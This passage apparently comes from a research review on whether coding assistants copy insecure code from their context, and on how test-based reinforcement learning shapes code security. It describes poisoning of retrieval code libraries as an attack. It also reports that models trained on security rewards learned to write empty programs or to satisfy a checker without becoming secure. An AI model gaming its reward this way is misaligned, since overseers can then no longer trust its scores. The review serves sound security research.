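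The benchmark is also easy to repeat. According to the project's documentation, Meta's *Secure Code Benchmark*, one command runs each test and the detector scores every answer automatically. Abazar and colleagues' run is a rough check on repeatability. Their CodeLlama-13B passed 137 of the 227 C tasks, and Meta's had passed 138 of the 227 C instruct prompts almost three years earlier. The Python results were further apart, at 76% against 67%, which may reflect different settings. Because the prompts and detector are fixed, a developer can at least tell whether a new model triggers the detector's rules more often than the last one did.

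### Why a failed test need not be a copied flaw

CyberSecEval doesn't sort its prompts by whether the visible code is secure, and it has no second version of each prompt with that code changed. If the detector flags a string-joined query in `find_user`, for example, the ten lines above it might contain `find_order` with the same flaw, a properly parameterised query, or only some imports and a comment. CyberSecEval treats all three as the same kind of test. Its score is therefore the share of secure-looking answers in one uncontrolled context per task.

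A failed autocomplete test could have several causes. The model may write that flaw whatever code surrounds it, which is the base rate. It may have copied the flaw from the ten lines. It may have memorized the next line of the original file during training. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this risk and label prompts with the source repository so that developers can keep those files out of training. Or the ten lines may make the flaw hard to avoid, for instance by ending halfway through a string-joined query. The detector also checks the answer against all its rules for insecure practices, so it may find a different flaw from the one in the original code.

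Comparing CyberSecEval's autocomplete and instruct tests doesn't show whether seeing flawed code makes a model's answers less secure. Only the autocomplete test gives the model existing code, and all six models in the table failed the instruct test more often. But the instruct requests were also derived from flawed code, and they sometimes name the insecure function. The instruct answers may also be whole programs instead of the next few lines, which gives the detector more to find. The higher instruct failure rate also doesn't hold in every language. On Python, the detector flagged 50% of GPT-4's autocomplete answers and 37% of its instruct answers.

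The comment experiment comes closer to testing the effect of context, because Hariharan and colleagues changed the comments and left the surrounding code in place. The results suggest that models respond to written cues about insecure practices. But a comment that mentions a weak hash function may work as an instruction to use it, which is different from imitating insecure code. Removing the comment can also remove part of the task, so the model might pass by writing code that does something else.

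Abazar and colleagues did vary the code itself, using CyberSecEval tasks. They studied retrieval, in which a tool looks up existing code in a library and adds it to the prompt. In one experiment, they filled the library with vulnerable code chosen to resemble each request. In another, the library held mostly repaired code, with vulnerable versions of some typical entries mixed in. They present both as attacks on the library, but say the results are also relevant to libraries that contain old, buggy code by accident. The pass rates below combine their results for C, C++, Java and Python.

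| Model | No examples | Mixed library | Vulnerable code resembling the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62% | 66% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 62% | 65% | 50% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 67% | 67% | 51% |

Vulnerable code that resembled the task lowered the pass rate by 12 to 17 points compared with no examples. A longer prompt is unlikely to explain the drop, because the mixed library also added code and did little or no harm. The drop was 23 to 28 points in Python, but in Java two of the three models did slightly better with the vulnerable examples than with none.

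This is reasonable evidence that these three models copy insecure practices, though all three are small and old by late 2026 and nobody tested whether the answers worked. The experiment also lacks secure examples that resemble the task as closely as the insecure ones do. The examples in the mixed library were probably less relevant as well as less often vulnerable, so relevance could explain part of the gap between the last two columns.

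## Do chat models and editor assistants copy insecure code placed in front of them?

In 2021, Copilot ran on a model trained mostly to continue text. Later coding tools use instruction-tuned chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude, and editors now send these models far more than the open file. A better-trained model might ignore insecure code in its context, but a larger context also exposes it to more of that code.

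Degges (2024), in *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities in your projects*, asked Copilot for a database query that searches product names and descriptions, and it suggested a parameterised one. He then added a string-joined query to a file in a neighbouring tab and repeated the request, and Copilot suggested a string-joined query too. The example is vivid but weak evidence, because he shows only one attempt in each condition and Copilot's suggestions vary even when the context stays the same. He was also writing for Snyk, which sells security scanning tools.

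*Do AI Coding Assistants Make Bad Coders Worse?* (Hannaford, SANS, 2025) compares Copilot's output in two whole projects, one that follows secure coding practices and one with known vulnerabilities. This is closer to everyday use, but two projects can differ in many ways besides security, so the comparison can't isolate copying.

### Flawed code left in comments

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment instead of deleting it. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a language model still processes them as part of its input. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. CodeQL detected defects in 21% of the commented-out lines it could scan.

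For their experiment, the researchers took 1,000 Python files with a defect that CodeQL had found, cut out the defective lines and asked an assistant to fill the gap. They then repeated the task with the missing lines restored as a comment, at 11 positions from eight lines above the gap to three lines below it. A simplified version of one case looks like this:

```python
sock = socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM)
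# secure_sock = ssl.wrap_socket(sock, ca_certs="server.pem")

# (the assistant writes its code here)

secure_sock.connect(("localhost", 20000))
```

The commented-out call sets up an encrypted connection without specifying a protocol version, so the program may use an outdated, insecure one. CodeQL checked whether the assistant's code had the same defect as the original.

Huang and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows defective outputs per 1,000. The last two columns cover tests with a comment placed one line below the gap.

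| Assistant and model | No comment | Flawed comment, average of 11 positions | Flawed comment just below | Same, with instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 483 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 502 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 533 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 717 | 751 | 714 |

On average, the flawed comments increased the number of defects by 21 to 25%, or 9 to 13 percentage points. The largest relative increase was 58%, from 416 defective outputs to 658, for Copilot with Claude when the comment was three lines below the gap.

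Only 207 of the 1,000 original defects were vulnerabilities, while 340 were maintainability problems, which make code harder to work with but don't necessarily help an attacker. The increases above combine all categories. Huang and colleagues report lower defect rates for vulnerabilities than for other types, and suggest that developers may have tuned their products against the most serious flaws.

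In Copilot, defects rose by 44 to 58% when the comment was below the gap, but only by 5 to 13% when it was above. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how Copilot uses the code below the gap, although they couldn't inspect its method. How much a model copies seems to depend partly on the tool it runs in.

The longer prompt doesn't explain the increase in defects. As a control, the researchers inserted random, defect-free commented-out code of the same length, which led to fewer defects than the flawed code did. But the random code was also irrelevant to the task. The flawed code was what used to be in the gap, including the parts that worked. Without it, the assistant might avoid the original defect by writing something that doesn't do the same job. A commented-out, repaired version of the same lines would have been a better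 control, and functional tests would have shown whether the generated code worked.

Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each comment and found that defects still rose by 10 to 32% on average. They argue that the assistants therefore reason about flawed code instead of copying it. This conclusion seems too strong, because in the example above, half the comment is enough to show the risky call, and the flaw is a setting that the call leaves out. Marking the comments with a "Vulnerable" tag didn't help much either, as defects still rose by 15 to 32% on average.

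Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code reduced total defects by 5 to 22%. The researchers consider this insufficient, but the totals include defects that the assistants would have written without that code. A fairer measure is how much of the increase caused by the commented-out code the instruction removed. With Claude, it removed 29% of the increase in Copilot and 23% in Cursor. With GPT-4o, it removed 55% in Copilot and all of it in Cursor, where defects fell below the level without commented-out code, so the instruction may have changed more than the use of that code.

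### Suggestions based on recent edits

Autocomplete proposes code at the cursor. *Next-edit suggestions*, which arrived in 2025, also propose changes elsewhere in the file or in other files, and the developer accepts each one by pressing Tab. To predict the next change, the editor must track what the developer has been doing. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, read the source code of two editors with this feature, Zed and Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot, to see what the editors send to the model.

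Typing, deleting, moving the cursor or selecting text can all trigger a new prompt. The prompt contains the code around the cursor, the definitions it relies on from other files, an outline of the file and any current error messages. It also contains snippets the developer recently viewed and a list of recent edits, each recorded as lines removed and lines added. The list keeps text that the developer has since undone, so if someone types a string-joined `find_order` and then undoes it, the flaw disappears from the file but can remain in the prompt.

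Lyu and colleagues built test scenarios from Java code in popular GitHub repositories. In each of the scenarios below, the code at the cursor was safe and the insecure code was in another part of the context:

- **Edit history:** the recent edits included an unsafe pattern, such as a string-joined SQL query, while the current code used a safe one.
- **Undone edit:** the developer had typed a password or similar credential into the code and immediately undone it.
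- **Test code:** the project's tests handled file paths unsafely, and the developer was editing a production file, meaning code that real users would run.

The researchers ran ten scenarios of each kind on Zeta, the open model behind Zed's suggestions, repeating each scenario ten times with prompts they had reconstructed. They then tested each scenario once by hand in four editors.

| Insecure code in | Zeta | Cursor | Copilot | Trae | Zed |
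|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit history | 33% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Undone edit | 100% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Test code | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These high rates don't measure how much the insecure context changed the models' output, because Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the scenarios with secure code in the history or the tests, or with no related code there. A model that never validates file paths would score 100% on the test-code scenarios whatever the tests contained. The models also wrote insecure code without a bad example. When the researchers left a gap for encryption or hashing code and didn't hint at which algorithm to use, Zeta chose a weak one 90% of the time and the four editors averaged 57.5%.

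The undone-edit results are harder to attribute to a base rate, at least where the suggestion restored the credential the developer had removed, because a model is unlikely to invent the same password by chance. But repeating a secret is different from adopting an insecure way of writing code. The edit-history scenarios test the latter more directly, and the suggestions often followed the unsafe pattern in the history instead of the safe one at the cursor. With ten cases per editor, however, a score of 7 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. Zed's score of 0 is also odd given that Zeta scored 33%, so the reconstructed prompts may not match what the editor sends.

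Lyu and colleagues describe their figures as failure rates under conditions designed to trigger each problem, not estimates of how often it occurs in ordinary work. They also surveyed developers and students, mostly through one large company. Of the 269 respondents whose answers they kept, 62.4% said they had seen suggestions to use test data, such as hard-coded keys, in production code, and 12.3% said they explicitly check the security of suggestions.

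### An experiment that found no significant copying

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey paper that includes new experiments. They took 200 vulnerable functions covering 75 CWE types from BigVul, a collection of real flaws in C and C++ projects. BigVul also has the patched version of each function. They showed six models either the vulnerable or the patched version, with the same instructions, then checked the new code for the original type of flaw.

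| Model | Judged vulnerable after patched function | Judged vulnerable after vulnerable function | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | +1.0 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | +3.0 |

No difference was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that modern models resist reproducing vulnerabilities from a single example. The three reasoning models (o3, Gemini and Qwen3) had slightly larger gaps than the other three, 4.2 points on average compared with 2.3, but that difference is much too small to interpret with this sample.

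The comparison between patched and vulnerable versions is a strength that neither *Comment Traps* nor *Tab, Tab, Bug* has. The task is less realistic, because a developer who asks for `find_user` next to `find_order` wants nearly the same logic again. The main prompt instructed the model to write a function that solved a different problem in a different domain, in the same programming style but with different names, and not to copy the exact logic. For example, after reading code that parses a network packet without checking its length, a model could write a function that averages exam marks.

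The judging method is another concern, because Wu and colleagues relied on a language model rather than an exploit check or conventional static analysis. They gave the model each new function, named the CWE type and asked for a yes or no answer. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the six models did poorly when asked with a similar prompt whether BigVul functions were vulnerable, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66. F1 combines precision and recall, and a detector that flags everything would normally score 0.67 on a sample that is half vulnerable, as theirs was. The models did better on translated code, where Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.875, so the judge's accuracy on the newly written functions is uncertain.

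The paper's figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, for an average of 47.8 functions per model, the output had the flaw only when it followed the vulnerable version, and for 31.2, only when it followed the patched version. With 200 functions, the gap should be 8.3 percentage points, but the average gap in the table is 3.3.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how closely the example matched the task. Huang and colleagues used the lines that the assistant had to replace, while Wu and colleagues asked for something different from the example. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that received examples from a code library. The more similar a vulnerable example was to the request, the more often the models wrote insecure code. With one closely matched example,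 48% of CodeLlama's output was vulnerable. The paper studies this as an attack, but a model could retrieve accidentally flawed code in the same way. The CyberSecEval retrieval experiment also found that vulnerable code did the most harm when it resembled the task.

Wu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They tried three other prompts, including one that asked for related functionality and one that told the model to mirror the example's input validation, memory management and error handling "(or lack thereof)". They report consistent results across all the prompts, which would be surprising if similarity were the main cause. However, the results for all the prompts relied on the same kind of judge.

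The type of flaw may also matter. The Bayesian account of copying predicts that models will copy consistent habits from context more than one-off slips. Building SQL queries by joining strings is a habit that is obvious in the code. Many flaws in C projects are more like slips, such as one missing check in an otherwise carefully written function. The patched and vulnerable versions may then differ by only a line or two and give the model almost the same evidence about the author.

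How common a flaw is also limits an example's effect. Wu and colleagues most often found buffer overflows, integer overflows and the use of null pointers. C code is prone to all of these, so a model may write them whichever version of the example it has seen. Some other flaws can't occur in the new function at all, even if the example contains them. Lin and colleagues found that the effect of vulnerable examples varied by flaw type. The BigVul sample averages fewer than three functions per type, which is too few to settle the question.

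Models may also copy more when they need the existing code to complete the task. In the socket example, the last line uses `secure_sock`, so the assistant has to create it, and the comment shows how. The BigVul task doesn't depend on the example in this way. The agent experiments by Sun and colleagues also suggest this. The average gap was 35 points when the new code had to fit into an existing C or C++ project and about 8 when it could stand alone, although the languages and flaws differed as well.

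Finally, the BigVul experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An inaccurate judge makes any real gap look smaller. Suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of the vulnerable outputs and a share $f$ of the secure ones, and that these shares are the same in both groups. Then

$$\text{observed gap} = (s - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

With invented but plausible values of $s = 0.70$ and $f = 0.45$, the judge's F1 score on a balanced sample would be 0.65. A true gap of 20 points would appear as 5 points, which is close to what Wu and colleagues observed for o3 and Gemini.

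The sample is also small for this purpose. With 200 functions in each group and rates near 45%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an observed gap of 14 points, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 6 points. Yu and colleagues found that one insecure exemplar raised the rate of correct-but-exploitable code by 6.3 points. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,000 functions per group, even with a perfect judge.

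All six differences in the table are positive, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each were equally likely to be positive or negative. The models all saw the same functions, so their results aren't fully independent, but the pattern fits a small amount of copying at least as well as none. The experiment is evidence against a very large effect under these conditions. A gap like the 94 points Pearce and colleagues measured in Copilot would have appeared as more than 20 points even with the inaccurate judge in the example above.

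## What does reinforcement learning on functional tests teach a model about copied flaws?

Every experiment so far tested a finished model. Reasoning training changes the model, and when the task is coding, the reward usually comes from functional tests. The arithmetic of a single training step explains a good deal about how such a reward can affect the model's tendency to write insecure code.

### One training step, worked through

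The training repeats a short cycle. The model writes several programs for the same task, and the training software runs the tests on each one and gives it a reward, in the simplest case 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The software then adjusts the model so that programs that scored above the group's average become more likely and programs that scored below it become less likely. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the strength of the adjustment for program $i$ is its *advantage*:

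$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the program's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the basic version, the same advantage applies to every token of the program. If a program fails because of a misspelled column name, the training step also discourages the way the program builds its query, which had nothing to do with the failure.

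Suppose the model writes eight versions of `find_user`. Four use placeholders, so they are secure, and the other four join strings, so they are open to SQL injection. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| What happens in the tests | Secure programs that pass | Insecure programs that pass | Average advantage, secure | Average advantage, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything passes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
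| Two secure programs fail for an unrelated reason | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| A test looks up the name O'Brien | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | +1 | −1 |

When everything passes, each reward equals the mean. All the advantages are zero, and the step teaches the model nothing about SQL injection.

Now suppose two of the secure programs return the result in the wrong format. The group has six rewards of 1 and two of 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or +0.58, and each failing one gets −1.73. The secure programs average −0.58 and the insecure ones +0.58. The training step makes string joining more likely, although neither failure was related to security.

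The apostrophe in O'Brien breaks the string-joined query, so all four insecure programs fail that test. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the secure programs get +1 and the insecure ones get −1. The test's author may have meant only to check that the code handles surnames with apostrophes.

The general rule is that training moves a trait only as far as the trait correlates with reward. If a share $q$ of the programs is secure and $\rho$ is the correlation between being secure and being rewarded, then the secure programs' average advantage is

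$$\bar{A}_{\text{secure}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

With four programs of each kind, the square root is 1 and the average advantage equals the correlation. Over many tasks, failures that are equally common in both kinds of program will mostly cancel out, but even a small persistent difference will build up. For example, if placeholders are slightly harder to get right, string joining gains a little on each step.

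### How often do functional tests notice a flaw?

Benchmarks that run both functional and security tests on the same code suggest that functional tests often miss security flaws. If they caught these flaws often, most steps would resemble the O'Brien case.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of real Python projects. Programmers had first written these features with vulnerabilities that were later fixed. The researchers took each project's vulnerable version, deleted the feature and asked a coding agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Each task has on average 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

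Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) later ran newer models on SusVibes in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. Their figures below are averages over three agent programs. The last column assumes they counted a solution as secure only if it also worked, as Zhao and colleagues did.

| Model | Passes functional tests | Also secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
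|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025 study) | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% | 12.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate on the tasks was 13 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, but its share of secure solutions was only half a point higher.

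SusVibes can't show how often a project's own tests catch vulnerabilities, because Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. They took the security tests from the commit that fixed the flaw, and a flaw that the project's tests had caught before release would never have needed such a fix. Within these tasks, though, an agent that exactly reproduced the original code, including its flaw, would pass all the functional tests.

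Results are less extreme on smaller tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* tested 32 models on CWEval, which has 119 single-function tasks in five languages, with 100 attempts per task. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's score on the functional tests rose from 69% to 94%, while its share of working but insecure code hardly changed. OpenAI's share fell by about 20 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then stopped falling.

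BaxBench tests models on writing whole web back ends. According to the survey *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (2026), it has 392 tasks, and many of the programs can't be tested for security because they never run properly. Kadam reports that exploits succeeded on around half of the programs that did work. *SecureForge* (2026) found that even when researchers told GPT models to write secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid, more than 13% of the code that passed unit tests was vulnerable.

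Ordinary tests catch some flaws. A write past the end of a buffer may crash the program on normal input, and some libraries don't allow the insecure choice. One weakness in CWEval, CWE-347, concerns signed tokens, which a program should accept only if they use the expected signing algorithm. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% of those in C had the flaw, but only 4% of those in Python. The Python library reads a token only if the programmer names the algorithm, so code that leaves it out would fail any test that reads a token.

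Other flaws almost never affect ordinary use. In log injection, an attacker puts a line break into a message to forge an extra log entry. Response splitting is a similar attack on web headers. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* found that nearly every model still wrote code with these two flaws almost every time. Many samples checked that a header had the right data type, then used its value without removing line breaks. A functional test might well cover the type, but would rarely include a line break.

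However, functional tests can't be the only influence on security. Flaws that let an attacker choose which server a program contacts became less common in every model family, although ordinary tests would rarely catch them. Released models differ in their data, size and every stage of training, so isolating the effect of the tests requires a controlled experiment.

### Training on tests alone

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under several rewards, including the share of functional tests passed, a score of 1 if their own static analysis tool found no problem and 0 otherwise, and a combination of the two. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned prediction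 instead of the group's average.

They ran this on three sets of tasks. One required database queries, another covered a mix of weaknesses, and the third consisted of programming-contest problems. For the contest problems, the checker looked for poor maintainability, such as missing type annotations, rather than security flaws. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on tasks it had not seen in training:

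| Tasks | Reward in training | Passes functional tests | Passes checker | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | None (untrained) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| SQL queries | Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| SQL queries | Checker only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| SQL queries | Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Mixed weaknesses | None (untrained) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Mixed weaknesses | Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
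| Mixed weaknesses | Checker only | 34.2% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Mixed weaknesses | Both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |
| Contest problems | None (untrained) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Contest problems | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Contest problems | Checker only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Contest problems | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

On the SQL tasks, training on tests alone nearly eliminated secure code. Before training, the model wrote 55 working programs for the 85 test tasks, and the checker flagged 5 of them. Afterwards it wrote 74 working programs, and the checker flagged 71. The flagged share of working code also rose in the smaller models, from 55% to 93% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 51% to 97% in the smallest.

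We wouldn't expect a reward unrelated to security to shift all three models so far in the same direction, so string joining must have earned more reward on these tasks. Yao and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that placeholders are easier to get wrong. The number of values has to match the number of placeholders, and a placeholder can't stand for a column name or a sort order. Such mistakes can stop code from running, which in this setup earned a reward of −1, lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If this is the reason, what happened with the two failing secure programs would have recurred across hundreds of tasks.

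On the mixed weaknesses, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote working programs for 49 of 164 tasks before training and 128 after, but the code was no more secure. The checker flagged 63% of the working programs both times, so the number that worked but were flagged rose from 31 to 81. In the two smaller models, the flagged share of working code rose by 12 and 17 percentage points.

The contest problems are a useful comparison because Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so annotating the code properly has almost no effect on whether it passes the tests. Tests-only training left the maintainability of the 7-billion-parameter model's code almost unchanged.

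Yao and colleagues also tried a setup close to the O'Brien case, in which they replaced the static checker in the reward with security tests that run the code and kept the functional tests. After this training, 89% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs for the SQL tasks passed the static checker, compared with 6% after training on functional tests alone. The problem is therefore what the tests cover, rather than their use as a reward.

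The SQL result may not apply directly to the models people use now. The models tested were small and trained on only 339 SQL tasks, whereas reasoning training covers many kinds of problem. The checker also relied on rules of thumb, and its designers preferred false alarms to missed flaws. Nobody confirmed the flagged queries with exploits, so the trained models could have switched to a safe style that the checker wrongly flagged, although that seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 5 flagged programs to 71.

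Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, ran a related comparison with their method, SecCoderX. They trained a second language model to recognise vulnerabilities and used it to provide the security reward. To preserve function, they rewarded new code for resembling the original model's answer in length and structure, because writing tests for 24,000 varied prompts would have been impractical. The share of secure answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 47.6% to 54.0% with the full reward, but only to 48.1% without the security reward. This fits the rule, but it is weak evidence about functional tests because the training didn't use any.

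*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) unintentionally provides a real example of a reward that never varies. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on contest problems, with 40% of the reward coming from the static analyser Bandit. When they evaluated the trained models on 20 prompts, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program, so every program got the same security score. Contest programs mostly read numbers and print answers, and seldom touch a database, a password or a file name, so training on them gives a model few chances to learn good or bad security habits.

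### What a security reward adds

Adding a security score changes the advantages when all eight versions of `find_user` pass the functional tests. Suppose half the reward comes from those tests and half from a perfect security check. The secure programs score 1 and the insecure ones 0.5, for a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The advantages are then +1 and −1, as in the O'Brien case. Under GRPO, the advantages would be the same even if security counted for only 1% of the reward, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the difference. The size of the weight would matter more in groups where some programs also failed functional tests.

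In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model passed the functional tests on the SQL tasks only slightly less often with the combined reward than with the tests-only reward (85.9% versus 87.1%), and the checker no longer flagged anything. The security part of the reward reached its ceiling earlier in training than the functional part. At least for SQL injection, writing safe code seems easier to learn than writing code that passes the tests.

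Without functional tests, a model can earn a security reward by writing code that does nothing. In early experiments on CyberSecEval prompts, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only when their checker found no security flaws, and the model learned to write empty programs and comments. SecCoderX includes a length reward partly to prevent this. Removing that reward lowered the share of secure answers by 5.7 points, almost as much as removing the security reward did.

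A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without becoming secure. Yao and colleagues used the same checker for both the reward and the evaluation, so a score of 100% may partly reflect what the checker misses. Le and colleagues tested this by training models on the mixed-weakness tasks under six security rewards, then judging them with security tests that none of the rewards had used. They used GRPO with eight programs per task and repeated each training run three times. Functional tests made up half the reward in every case.

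| Source of the security reward | Working and secure, 3-billion model | Working and secure, 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker from Yao and colleagues | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Language model trained to score security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Both of these | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Generated attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Generated attacks and static checker | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Generated attacks and trained scorer | 52.0% | 77.3% |

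Each of the six models kept scoring higher on its own reward during training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, scores from the static checker and the trained scorer kept rising while performance on the independent tests declined. Averaging these two rewards didn't help, but adding generated attacks did. The original study, which judged code with its own checker, reported that 60.4% of a 3-billion-parameter model's code was working and secure, far above the 38.8% here. The two studies also used different training algorithms, so the checker's leniency may not explain the whole difference.

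The attack-based reward runs the program on hostile inputs and marks it as insecure only if the run shows a violation, such as attacker-supplied text reaching a system command. To save time, Le and colleagues generated the attacks once and reused them throughout training. They warn that a model could specialise in resisting those particular attacks. Their comparison also lacks a model trained only on functional tests, so it shows which security reward works best but not how much each adds beyond functional tests.

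Errors in a checker weaken the reward even if the model never exploits them. As with the inaccurate judge in the BigVul experiment, the difference in reward between secure and insecure programs shrinks to the share of insecure programs flagged minus the share of secure ones flagged. Le and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged 34% of the insecure cases and 18% of the secure ones in CWEval code, which leaves 16% of the difference. Their own rules for judging a recorded attack caught 97% and wrongly flagged 2%, which leaves 95%. The 95% figure assumes that someone already has a working attack, which is often hard to get.

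Language models aren't necessarily better judges than static analysis. GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when it judged the source code and 88% when it judged a record of the attack. SecCoderX's reward model flags 81% of vulnerable code, but about four in ten of its flags are wrong. Even a weak signal can improve a model if the signal is right more often than it's wrong and the model doesn't learn the signal's blind spots.

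The same thing happens when a finished model revises its code in response to feedback. Over five rounds of revision on CWEval, the share of GPT-5.4 mini's programs that a language model judge rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but hidden tests showed no improvement. With feedback from recorded attacks, the share of code that was both working and secure rose from 61% to 87%. Kadam similarly found that, across the field, security techniques reduced the number of warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

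Researchers have also tried assigning credit to individual tokens instead of whole programs, which could avoid punishing a good query for an unrelated mistake. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on nearly all security measures than PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model, which was also trained for security. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much token-level rewards contributed.

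### Would this training change copying?

These training experiments measure how often a model writes insecure code for a given set of prompts, which is closer to a base rate than to copying. None of them tests the same model, before and after training, with secure and with insecure related code in its context. Conclusions about copying therefore have to rest on the training rule and indirect evidence.

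Ordinary bugs are the simplest case. If a model copies a loop that stops one step early, its program will probably fail a test, so training should discourage the copying. Models trained on tests should therefore repeat fewer ordinary bugs than the Codex models of 2021 did. Current models are at least good at repairing bugs. In SWE-bench Verified, a system must resolve reported problems in real projects, and its fixes are checked with tests. The leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam, although OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark because its contents had increasingly appeared in models' training data.

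But these systems differ from earlier ones in many ways besides test-based training. A SWE-bench task also describes the problem to fix, and fixing a described problem is a different skill from noticing an unmentioned bug in a neighbouring function while writing something else. A model could become excellent at fixing described problems and still copy the neighbouring function's bug.

Even if a model learns to avoid copying ordinary bugs, it may not apply this to security flaws. It might do so if it learns a general habit of checking existing code before relying on it. Models often have the necessary knowledge already, as *SecPI* (2026) notes that reasoning models can avoid vulnerabilities effectively when instructed to. However, the tests-only experiment gives little sign that better correctness brings better security. On the mixed weaknesses, the number of working programs more than doubled,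 but the share of them that was flagged did not fall in any of the three models. Larger models with broader training might generalise better. Kadam found that security rises with overall capability across thirteen current models, but that correlation can't separate the effect of the tests from everything else developers do.

Test-based training might even increase copying. In a real project, following the existing code is often the best way to get the table names, helper functions and return format right. Suppose four of the eight programs imitate `find_order` and pass, while the other four start from scratch and one of them fails. The imitators' average advantage is +0.38 and the others' is −0.38. If `find_order` builds its query by joining strings, this step rewards copying that flaw along with the rest of the code. It would reward copying just as much if `find_order` were secure, so training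 might make the model more likely to copy both secure and insecure code from its context. This follows from the formula, but none of the studies above tested it.

Strong copying would also make a good security test less useful. If a model joined strings 94% of the time after seeing an insecure example, as the early Copilot did, about six in ten groups of eight would contain no secure program. In those groups, a test with the name O'Brien in it would fail all eight programs, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the failure. Training could avoid this by sampling more programs, or by starting with prompts that lead to both secure and insecure code.

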